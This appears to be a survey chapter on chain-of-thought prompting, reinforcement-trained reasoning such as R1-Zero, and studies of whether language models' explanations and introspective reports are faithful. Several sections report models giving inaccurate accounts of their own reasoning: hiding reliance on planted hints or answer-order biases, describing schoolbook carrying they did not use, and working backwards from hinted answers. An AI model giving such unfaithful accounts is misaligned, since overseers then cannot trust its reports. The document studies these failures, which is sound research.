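As Gwern warns, AI Dungeon is also imperfect evidence about base models, because its developers had tuned their version of GPT-3 on text adventures. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell instead used OpenAI's service and did not guide each step. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), they added sentences such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" to their prompts. One of their examples defines f(x) as x times x and asks for f(f(3)). GPT-3 worked out that f(3) is 9, but gave 27 as the final answer instead of 81. The paper has no success rates for such prompts, so it shows only that the base model would write out steps when prompted to.

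Reynolds and McDonell explained that this might help because a model that must answer in its first token has only one pass through the network to find the answer, like a pupil taking an exam without scratch paper. They added that the prompt has to discourage an early answer, because any reasoning that follows only justifies the answer already given.

### Training a model to use a scratchpad

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on the Google base models that could write short programs but generally couldn't predict what a program would output. They had the models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally the answer, 86.

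Researchers trained models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums with numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with scratchpads learned to add, while even the largest model failed without one. On sums with nine or ten digits, longer than any in the training data, models without scratchpads failed completely and those with scratchpads improved with size. But the researchers trained this ability directly, using a data set they made for the task.

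The researchers also tried scratchpads with the 137-billion-parameter base model, giving it a few examples in the prompt and no further training. On polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, where the model worked out each term separately, accuracy rose from 8.8 to 20.1 per cent. On small artificial Python programs, where it wrote down the variables after every line, accuracy rose from 11 to 26.5 per cent. The Python result depended on lenient scoring, because the model never gave the final value the requested name and would have scored about zero under the original rule.

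Scratchpads did not always help. When Nye and colleagues trained the large model to trace real programs using only MBPP's 374 training problems, it got 5 per cent of the outputs right, compared with 10 per cent for a model trained to give the output directly. Longer calculations also need longer scratchpads, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models can have difficulty using long ones reliably.

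### Chain-of-thought prompting

A scratchpad has a fixed format that someone must design for each task. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used ordinary sentences instead and did no training.

One example of chain-of-thought prompting is about Roger, who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. In a normal few-shot prompt, the worked example gives only "The answer is 11." The chain-of-thought version includes the steps: Roger started with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After the normal prompt, the model answered 27. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

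The researchers wrote eight such examples and used them for four sets of arithmetic problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the hardest, GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. Whether a model had already been instruction-tuned matters because tuning data can contain worked solutions.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
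| PaLM | Base | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | Base | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | Base | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| LaMDA | Probably base | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | Probably base | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | Probably base | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 series | Instruction-tuned | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 series | Instruction-tuned | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
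| Codex, 2022 version | Base, with much code | Undisclosed | 19.7 | 63.1 |

Google's PaLM provides the strongest evidence in the table because it was a base model and eight examples more than tripled its score. Eight short solutions can't teach a model arithmetic, and they didn't help the 8-billion-parameter version, so PaLM must have learned most of what it needed from predicting text. Step-by-step reasoning is therefore an untrained ability by this report's definition, although the web contains plenty of worked solutions. The GPT-3 results are much weaker evidence because OpenAI had tuned those models on instructions.

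Wei and colleagues say that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. But the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM also tripled its score in their tests, which suggests a lower threshold. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, which often made their answers worse. The researchers read 45 of the 62-billion-parameter model's mistakes and classed 20 as misunderstandings and 18 as missing steps. When asked how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire, for example, it multiplied 4 by 6. The largest model converted feet to inches first and got 8.

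The researchers also read 50 solutions by LaMDA that ended in the right answer, and the reasoning was sound in all but two. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46 per cent were almost right, with a minor mistake such as a miscalculation.

The benefit was largest for problems with several steps. Problems with one step gained little or nothing, as did a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The wording of the examples also mattered. In one task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had each flipped it or left it alone. The model answered 99.6 per cent correctly with one researcher's examples and 71.4 per cent with another's, while guessing would give 50. Two of the researchers failed to write any examples that got the model to reverse a list of five items, but with a third researcher's examples it did so perfectly. A poor score from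 one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

### "Let's think step by step"

Takeshi Kojima and colleagues removed the examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), they added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then prompted it again for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K.

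The model that did this was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The early abstract, quoted in the forum post *Impact of let's think step by step is all you need*, calls it "an off-the-shelf 175B parameter model", which was easy to misread. The phrase also worked on the base PaLM model, raising its score on GSM8K from 12.5 to 43.0 per cent. The original GPT-3 improved too, but its scores were much lower both with and without the phrase. Instruction tuning evidently made the phrase more effective but was not necessary for it to work.

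On MultiArith, starting the answer with "First," worked nearly as well as the original phrase, scoring 77.3 per cent. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5 per cent, slightly below using no phrase. Text that follows "First," is likely to be a series of steps, so the model continues with steps.

Gwern suggests that people rarely write out their working in full, so base models, which imitate human writing, usually go straight to an answer unless prompted to reason step by step. Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*, found some support for this. They gave models questions without asking for step-by-step reasoning, and had them start the answer with each of the ten or so most likely first tokens. The most likely token often led to an immediate wrong answer, but some of the others led to a worked solution. The models tended to give higher probability to final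 answers that followed a worked solution.

### Why writing out the steps helps

The simplest explanation for why step-by-step reasoning helps is that it gives the model more computation. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so an answer in the first token gets only 96 layers of calculation, however hard the question is. If the model writes 50 tokens first, it runs the whole network 50 more times, and each run can use the results of the earlier ones.

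In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) proved that an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of intermediate steps it may write grows as a polynomial in the length of the input. A transformer that has to answer at once is limited to a class of problems that most theorists believe is much smaller. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but next-token training might not find them.

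Running the network more times is not enough by itself to improve accuracy. Wei and colleagues prompted models to write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as with no dots. Unlike a written "9", a dot doesn't record an intermediate result for the next step to use. Writing only the equation didn't help much on GSM8K either, apparently because the models couldn't turn questions that complicated into an equation in one step. When the reasoning came after the answer, the benefit disappeared, so the examples weren't just helping the model retrieve relevant knowledge.

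*Why think step by step?* (2023), by Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman, bases a second explanation on the training text, which usually mentions closely connected things together. For example, few pages may discuss the climate of "France's capital" in those words, but many say that Paris is the capital of France, and many others describe the climate of Paris. A model asked about the climate of France's capital can therefore first write "the capital of France is Paris" and then use two connections that are common in its training text.

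To test this, the researchers generated artificial data from a network of variables, each of which influenced some of the others. A training example showed only a group of neighbouring variables, so some pairs never appeared together. The researchers then asked the trained model how likely one variable of such a pair was, given the other. With invented numbers, suppose that A makes B true 90 per cent of the time, and that C is true 80 per cent of the time when B is true and 20 per cent when it is not. Going through B gives

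p(C | A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A model that has never seen A and C together tends to predict C at its overall frequency, which might be 50 per cent.

The models estimated such probabilities more accurately when they first generated the variables in between, even when they chose which ones to generate. This happened only if the training examples had grouped neighbouring variables. When every example showed all the variables, the direct estimate was already good and intermediate steps did not help. Prystawski and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a simple chain of variables. Their networks were small and the data contained no language, so the study shows that locality is enough to make reasoning useful, but not that it is the main reason reasoning helps GPT-3 or PaLM.

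The two explanations apply to different problems. Someone multiplying two large numbers knows all the relevant facts but needs somewhere to write down intermediate results, while the question about France requires hardly any calculation.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Prompts draw out whatever reasoning a model already has. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before answering, but it published few details. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a full training method in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues describe R1-Zero, a model they made by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without first instruction-tuning it or giving it human examples of reasoning.

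The prompt told the model to reason first and then answer. For each problem, the model wrote a group of attempts. A program rewarded those with the right final answer, plus a little for following the format, and nothing judged the reasoning. The training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

It raised the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowered it for those in attempts with a negative advantage. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can therefore start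 only from problems that the base model sometimes solves.

DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, on a single attempt. After the training, R1-Zero solved 71.0 per cent. Its answers had grown from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly went back to check its work. While solving an algebra problem, it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Its answers mixed languages and were hard to read, so for the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a stage of training on readable examples.

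Other developers quickly adopted the approach. In a review of the year, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it the new major stage of training and wrote that models "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### How much the base model could already do

Several groups soon questioned how spontaneous this was. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the base model DeepSeek had started from already stopped to check itself in some of its answers to mathematics problems. They also found that the training formula divided the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token of a 2,000-token wrong answer received half the penalty of each token in a 1,000-token one. This encouraged long wrong answers and may explain some of the growth in answer length that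 DeepSeek reported.

Researchers at Essential AI found that self-correction begins to develop during pre-training. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), they gave base models worked solutions containing deliberate mistakes and checked whether the models still reached the right answer. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model sometimes did, and it improved with more pre-training. Adding the word "Wait," after the mistake also helped. This task was easier than R1-Zero's because there was always a mistake to find.

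The most discussed challenge came from Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with reinforcement-trained versions on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained versions were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with a hundred or more.

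An extreme example shows how this can happen. Suppose a trained model always solves 60 per cent of problems and never solves the rest, while its base model has a 5 per cent chance per attempt on 90 per cent of all the problems and no chance on the others. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60 per cent and the base model averages 4.5 per cent. With 100 attempts, the trained model still solves 60 per cent, but the base model solves 0.9 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), or about 89 per cent. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, by contrast, let it solve new problems.

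If the base model can already produce the solutions, a better way of choosing among them might replace the training. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raised the probability of each whole answer to a power, which favours answers that the base model already considers likely. Unlike favouring the likeliest token at each step, this can favour a less likely first token if few endings are plausible after it. Suppose a model starts with A 60 per cent of the time, followed by one of six equally likely endings, and with B 40 per cent of the time, always with the same ending. Squaring the probabilities of the first tokens and rescaling raises A to 69 per cent. Squaring the probabilities of the whole answers gives each of the six A answers a weight of 0.01 and the B answer 0.16, so after rescaling B has 73 per cent.

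Nobody can calculate this for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated it by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and keeping or rejecting the changes. Without further training, base models came close to their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics and did better on HumanEval. The method uses much more computation per answer, but it doesn't need a program to check whether an answer is right, so its results are stronger evidence than a high pass@k.

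### The case that training adds something

One objection to large values of k is that they reward lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 256 random guesses would have a 23 per cent chance of finding the right one. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' rare successes and found valid reasoning for most of the problems they checked. They also found the same pattern in programming, where guessing is very unlikely to succeed. But Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and a language model judged the reasoning sound. By this measure, the reinforcement-trained model kept its lead on recent AIME problems even with many attempts.

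Another objection is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide variety of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. But the starting model had already learned from R1's written reasoning, so it was not a base model.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that change a string of letters, gave them meaningless names so that the model could not have learned them from the web, and taught it each one separately. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions then enabled the model to solve problems that combined more than two, whereas training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not. The model already knew each function,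 so it gained a general way of combining them, which Codex lacked when a docstring listed several operations.

These results are compatible with Yue's if we distinguish having the parts of a solution from being able to put them together. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on, and pre-training supplies them. Whether reliably combining familiar steps into a long solution is a new skill depends partly on how we define a new skill. But a base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

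### The dispute in 2026

More recent work mostly supports the view that the training changes little inside the network. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), John Morris and colleagues got most of the usual improvement on school mathematics by adjusting only 13 numbers in a Qwen 2.5 model. Thirteen numbers are too few to hold a method for solving equations, so they must redirect the model to something it had already learned. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola report that small random changes to a pre-trained network's parameters often make it a specialist in some task.

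Jake Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, identified a pattern of activity in a base Llama model. Adding this pattern to a version of the model trained on R1's reasoning made that version go back and reconsider more often. Adding it to the base model had no such effect, so the pattern was present in the base model but not connected to this behaviour.

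The strongest models still rely heavily on written steps. Gwern summarises an estimate by Woodruff and colleagues (2026) that, without a chain of thought, frontier models succeed half the time on problems that take about three minutes. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that written reasoning improves accuracy but may not faithfully reflect what happens inside the model.

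Base models that could settle the question have become harder to find. Many of the experiments used Qwen 2.5, whose gains from random rewards had already suggested contamination. DeepSeek acknowledged that its base model's training text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so even R1-Zero may have started from a model trained on other models' reasoning. Developers now also add worked reasoning to their training data on purpose, as the makers of K2-Horizon did. PaLM's results from 2022 are less impressive, but they are better evidence of what prediction alone can teach, because hardly any machine-written reasoning existed when PaLM was trained.

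## 2021–2026: Models explaining their answers, and whether the explanations are true

People may ask a model to describe a program ("What does this function do?"), justify an answer ("Why is that the right answer?"), or report how it produced the answer ("How did you get that?"). A reader can check a description against the program and a justification against the facts, but can't look inside the network to check a report of how the model produced its answer. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the model's answer.

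### Describing programs and jokes

Codex wrote functions from docstrings, but it was hard to get it to write docstrings from functions, because programmers put the docstring before the code. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained a separate version on the standalone functions they had already collected for further training, with each docstring moved to the end. They used the usual next-token loss.

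Unit tests can't judge a description, so the researchers graded 10 docstrings by hand for each of the 164 HumanEval problems. They accepted a docstring only if it described the function accurately and fitted no other function. This version of Codex succeeded on 20.3 per cent of its attempts, while a version trained on the same functions in the normal order wrote correct programs 32.2 per cent of the time. The gap between the scores doesn't mean much, because people graded the docstrings and unit tests graded the programs. The researchers needed a separate version because learning to write code from descriptions had not made Codex good at writing descriptions from code, even though it had seen a vast number of the two paired together.

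Codex's typical mistakes in writing docstrings were to leave out a detail, such as rounding to two decimal places, or to invent a task from the function's name. It also produced docstrings like "I just found this function online", which programmers do write but which was false for Codex.

Explaining a joke needs no special order, since people on the web often explain jokes after telling them. In *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Google's announcement of the base model, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) reported that PaLM could explain new jokes that were not on the web, given a prompt with two worked examples. The joke they printed, about a whale, depends on the word "pod", which can mean a group of whales or a cluster of Google's chips. They called the explanations high quality but didn't report scores or how many jokes they tried.

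Later researchers tested joke explanations more systematically, using assistants rather than base models. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, found that ChatGPT explained valid jokes accurately. But when they gave it a text that wasn't a working joke, it made up a reason why the text was funny, so a fluent explanation doesn't show that a joke works.

Grading explanations is also partly subjective. For *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), one researcher spent about 40 hours scoring 4,800 explanations from eight models. The researcher scored accuracy and completeness separately, because a model can find the word that a pun depends on without giving both of its meanings. Two students who rescored 320 of the explanations agreed only moderately with the researcher.

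### Reasons for an answer that someone else supplied

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) tested whether the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, could justify answers. In one task, the model had to explain the answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In the other, it got two sentences and had to explain why the second was true, false or undecided given the first.

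Each prompt had between 8 and 24 worked examples, followed by a new question, its correct answer and the word "why?". One question contained two sentences, the first about a dog carrying an object in the snow and the second about a dog asleep in its dog house. The prompt gave the answer "false", and GPT-3 wrote, "A dog cannot carry something while asleep".

Crowdworkers compared GPT-3's explanations of 250 items per task with human-written ones from existing data sets. CoS-E and ECQA cover the everyday questions, and e-SNLI covers the sentence pairs. The table shows the crowdworkers' preferences as percentages.

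| Human-written explanations | Preferred GPT-3 | Preferred the human | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 78.9 | 7.2 | 13.9 |
| ECQA | 45.7 | 44.5 | 9.7 |
| e-SNLI | 40.7 | 49.6 | 9.7 |

The easy win over CoS-E reflects the poor quality of CoS-E's explanations more than the quality of GPT-3's. CoS-E's explanation for why applying for a job leads to being employed, for example, is "being employed applying for job". The results also depended on the example explanations in the prompt, which the researchers had written themselves for these comparisons. When they used examples from the data sets instead, crowdworkers preferred GPT-3 only 44.8, 34.4 and 24.8 per cent of the time.

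In a separate test, three people judged whether each explanation was acceptable. All three accepted 46.3 per cent of GPT-3's explanations for the everyday questions and 31.5 per cent for the sentence pairs. When GPT-3 made five attempts per item, all three accepted at least one explanation for 79.5 per cent of the questions and 51.2 per cent of the sentence pairs. Acceptability had a correlation of 0.31 with good grammar but only 0.05 with whether the explanation added new information, so an explanation that smoothly restated the answer could still be judged acceptable.

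GPT-3 evidently learned to write plausible reasons from its training text and a few examples. But it was explaining answers that Wiegreffe and colleagues had given it, not its own. They supplied the correct answer every time because raters tended to mark down explanations of answers they disagreed with. They also checked questions that GPT-3 got wrong when answering by itself, and found that it could still explain the correct answers competitively. Those explanations therefore came from a different process than the one by which GPT-3 had chosen its own answers.

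### Influences that the explanation leaves out

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) found a way to detect unfaithful explanations without looking inside the model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they wrote few-shot prompts whose examples always had the correct option first. Models then favoured the first option for the new question too. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the models' written reasoning justified the biased answer on other grounds without mentioning the pattern.

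If reordering the options in the examples changes a model's answer, the order must have been one of the causes, and an explanation that mentions only the content of the question leaves it out. Readers can't detect this omission from the explanation alone; they have to compare the model's answers under different orderings. Researchers later planted hints about the answer in prompts, and *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

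*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The paper takes cases that the hint test classed as unfaithful and replaces all the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning must have contributed to it. An answer can have several causes, so this is a fair objection to calling the reasoning a sham. But reasoning that omits the hint would still mislead someone who wants to know whether the hint swayed the model.

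### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested whether written reasoning affects the answer when the prompt is not designed to bias it. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a 175-billion-parameter model tuned to be an assistant. For each question they collected 100 samples of reasoning, then changed the reasoning and asked for the answer again.

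In one example, the model's answer clearly depended on its written steps. The researchers asked what percentage of a population owns at least four televisions if 30 per cent own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2 per cent. The researchers then changed 24 to 20 in the middle of its reasoning. The model continued from there and got 6 per cent, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67 per cent.

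In another test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn. If S(x) is the share of answers that stay the same when the model has only a fraction x of its reasoning, their measure is

dependence = 1 − average of S(x)

A model whose answers did not depend on its reasoning would score 0. The table gives this score for five of the eight sets, along with the equivalent for inserted mistakes and the percentage of correct answers with and without reasoning.

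| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Dependence, reasoning cut | Dependence, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic puzzles | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exams in 57 subjects | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On algebra problems, the model's answers with and without reasoning differed more than 60 per cent of the time. On easy science questions, the two answers were nearly always the same, so the model's explanation had little effect on its answer. On logic puzzles, reasoning changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy.

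Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, so its wording probably did not contain hidden information that was useful to the model. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no benefit, as in the earlier chain-of-thought experiments.

Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. Larger models also depended less on reasoning when doing sums, and reasoning mattered less on easier sums. This is probably because a model that can already solve a problem needs written reasoning less. Newer models solve more problems without written reasoning, so this difficulty has grown.

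These tests measure whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. A model could ignore its written steps and still happen to describe the steps it took internally. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent knowledge of the model's real process to compare with its account. They add that base models might rely more on their own written text than tuned models do.

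### How a model added 36 and 59

Two years later, other researchers at Anthropic could make that comparison for a simple sum. They had developed a method for finding features and tracing how they affect each other. Features are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 6". The researchers could also change a feature and see what happened to the output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

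"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two calculations that Claude 3.5 Haiku ran in parallel when asked for 36 + 59. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a 6 and a 9 give a 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it justifies the answer, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They traced the answer again in the conversation that included this question and found the same features as before.

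The tracing method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, even for short prompts, so the model may have done some carrying that the researchers missed. But they found the two paths directly, and the model's explanation included neither.

Anthropic also found a case in which the model's written reasoning matched its internal computation. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote out its steps, and features for the square root of 64 were active at the right point. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't work out, its written answer described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it in the network. When they included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hinted number to choose its intermediate steps.

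### Why prediction teaches the schoolbook answer

This kind of mismatch is unsurprising given next-token training. The model learned to explain addition from people's written descriptions of carrying the 1, which contain nothing about how the network itself adds.

The network learns to add from other text, wherever a sum is followed by its result. Training favours any calculation that makes the right digits more probable, even if it differs from the methods people are taught. Adding and explaining addition are therefore separate skills, learned from different examples, and training doesn't require the explanation to match the calculation. Anthropic's researchers suggest much the same explanation.

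A self-report can still be true. The model may happen to do what people do, or it may write its steps down first, so later tokens can depend on them. It may also have read a correct statement about itself, such as that it is a transformer, but it would repeat that statement even if something inside it had changed.

Real self-knowledge would also require what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing your own states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour. Pre-training doesn't obviously reward anything similar. Nearly all of the text is by somebody else, and information about the network's own state would rarely help predict it, so if models have privileged access, it is probably a by-product.

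### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access by comparing two models given the same evidence. They asked a model to predict a property of its own reply to a prompt, such as the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer at once, without writing the reply first.

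Before this training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt not in the training data. They also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If only the information in the examples mattered, the second model should do as well as the first, or better if it was more capable.

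Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o each predicted themselves more accurately than the other model predicted them. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. More training examples didn't close the gap. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

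As a further check, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of another model's replies, without telling it about the change. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. They suggest that the model internally simulates the beginning of its reply and uses that to identify the property it is asked about. This would explain why it failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story it would write.

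The advantage also disappeared on a more useful question, whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change a model's answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in particular ways, such as making risky choices or writing insecure code, and then asked the models to describe themselves. A model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure", although nobody had trained it to describe its code. It wouldn't need privileged access to itself to give this answer, since anyone who read the training examples could reach the same conclusion.

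*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a similar result on a much smaller scale. After ordinary fine-tuning taught Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to certain questions with arbitrary words, the model could name the first word of its reply. It may simply have learned to associate each question with a word.

Results from 2026 conflict on whether a model can predict or explain its own behaviour better than another model can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with 8 billion parameters to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour just as well when trained on the same facts, so there was no sign that models had privileged access to their own behaviour. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations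 by models from other families, even stronger ones.

### Planting a concept in the network

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a more direct test, which was to change a model's internal state and see whether the model noticed. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, first recorded the network's activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity after the same request about other words. The difference, v, stands for the concept of bread. While the model was answering an unrelated question, Lindsey added the concept to one layer:

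new activity = old activity + s × v

where s sets the strength. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether the model detected one.

With concepts injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly about 20 per cent of the time. A reply counted only if the report came before any mention of the concept, because otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting concepts also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no.

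In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies looked like real detection.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to write that. Normally the model answered that it was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread at an earlier point in the text, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. It apparently checked the word against its earlier internal state, which the conversation doesn't show.

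Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3 reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent replies and Llama 3.1 in 31.7 per cent. There were no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. But neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer, and 74.8 per cent of Qwen3's wrong guesses were "apple".

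The models therefore seem to detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then fill in a likely word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to an influential 1977 theory by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which holds that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour after the fact.

Even the detection is a bit doubtful. At one setting where the effect was strong, Qwen3 under injection also agreed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It agreed more often that it had received an injected thought, so a general tendency to agree with strange suggestions explains only part of the effect.

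Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that pushed the model towards a concept using only the prompt, without changing its internal activity. Four open models often classed these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect something odd, which could be in the text or in the network. They couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey had used, which may be better at telling the difference.

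### Which stage of training produces it

Binder's models needed special training, and Lindsey's best results came from models already trained as assistants. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether self-knowledge exists without such training, using 21 open models, both base and tuned, with up to 405 billion parameters.

They used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", because a language model's real preference between two sentences is easy to measure:

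preference = ln P(first sentence) − ln P(second sentence)

They also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model can inspect its own preferences, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

Song and colleagues identified a flaw in simple versions of this comparison, including Binder's. Very different models disagree about many things, so a model may predict itself better just because it is more similar to itself than to the other model. They therefore included models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. They found the same when they asked which next word was more likely instead of asking about grammar.

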